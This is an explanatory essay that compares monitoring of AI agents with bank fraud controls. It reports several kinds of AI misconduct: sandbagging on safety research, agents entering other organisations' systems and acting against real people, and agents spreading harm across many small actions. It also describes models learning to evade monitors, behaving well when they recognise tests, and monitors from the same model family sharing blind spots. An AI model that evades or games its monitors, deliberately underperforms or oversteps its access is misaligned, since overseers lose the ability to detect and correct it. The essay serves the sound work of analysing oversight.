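A monitor that scores each action separately can miss harm spread across several actions, just as a bank that checks each cash deposit separately will miss structuring. Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent deletes 200 old folders one by one. Each deletion looks like ordinary tidying, but together they destroy the only copy of an archive. Auto mode reduces this danger by showing the monitor the agent's earlier commands and by treating a chain of linked commands as one action, but it still has to approve or block one action at a time. A second monitor could read the finished transcript and assess what the whole session did, and a third could compare sessions by different agents working on the same system.

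### Training on alerts, and training against them

If a laboratory trains its next monitor on confirmed alerts and treats everything else as harmless, it will create the same label feedback loop as a fraud department.

AI laboratories face another problem that banks don't, because they train the agents as well as the monitor. If a laboratory penalises an agent during training whenever the monitor raises an alert, the agent may learn to stop misbehaving, or it may learn to misbehave only in ways the monitor doesn't recognise. Alerts fall either way, so the laboratory can't tell from their number which the agent has learned. Anthropic says it modified its training monitor to avoid rewarding models for evading it. The company's August disclosures include cases in which training had put grading pressure on models' written reasoning, which could make that reasoning a less accurate record for a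 monitor to read.

### Monitors from the same family

AI companies often use their own models as monitors. Auto mode used a Claude model to check Claude, and Claude reviewed the transcripts in the 481-million look-back. This is convenient, and a company's best model may well be the best monitor available. But two models from the same company are more likely to make the same errors than models from different companies, so a Claude monitor may accept a Claude agent's mistaken reasoning.

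The research on code review suggests that a laboratory shouldn't assume another company's model would be a better monitor than its own. It should test both models on cases it found by other means, such as user complaints or accidental discoveries like Anthropic's fourth incident, and see which of its own model's misses the other model catches. These cases are scarce, which is a good reason to keep all of them for testing instead of training.

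### When a model recognises the test

Planted tests can measure a monitor's recall, the share of attacks it catches, if they are designed well. Apollo inserted attacks into existing records, so the agent that had produced the records could not react and affect the result. This kind of test can still mislead if the attacks are unrealistic or if the monitor treats obvious tests differently.

The watched agent can spoil a live test, in which researchers give it an opportunity to misbehave, by recognising the test and behaving well. Suppose an agent would misbehave in 10% of real situations like the one in the test, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in all of those. The researchers will observe misbehaviour in only 2% of tests and may underestimate the danger. In baggage screening, a human screener who recognises a planted threat still reports it, so the airport instead overestimates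 the screener's skill.

AISI has found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Cotra raises the worry that training may have taught models to do well on alignment tests without making them safer elsewhere.

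Laboratories can make tests more realistic by building them from real tasks, but they can't easily check whether they have succeeded, because a model may recognise a test without showing it. Records of real use are therefore more valuable than any test, if the monitor receives them and someone reads a sample.

### Who would complain

Banks often learned from outsiders what their safeguards had missed. Cardholders reported theft, journalists investigated Scott Tucker, and police and prosecutors approached both banks about customers they were already pursuing. An AI laboratory learns of some failures in a similar way when its agents work for customers, who notice deleted files or broken programs.

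There are fewer outside signs that monitoring has failed when the agents work inside the AI company. Anthropic's risk report separately discusses "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it can across many tasks. If an agent did slightly poor work on safety research for a year, no victim would call and no money would be missing, as with money laundering. The research would simply progress more slowly, which could have many innocent causes.

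Outsiders harmed by an AI agent may not realise what happened. Anthropic found in its own transcripts that Claude had entered other organisations' systems, and then notified those organisations. Bot Mutiny reports that an OpenAI model reached four Australian government systems in June 2026 and that the company's notice arrived nearly three months later. In an incident AISI disclosed in August, agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people. After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests and added monitoring that works while a test is running, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.
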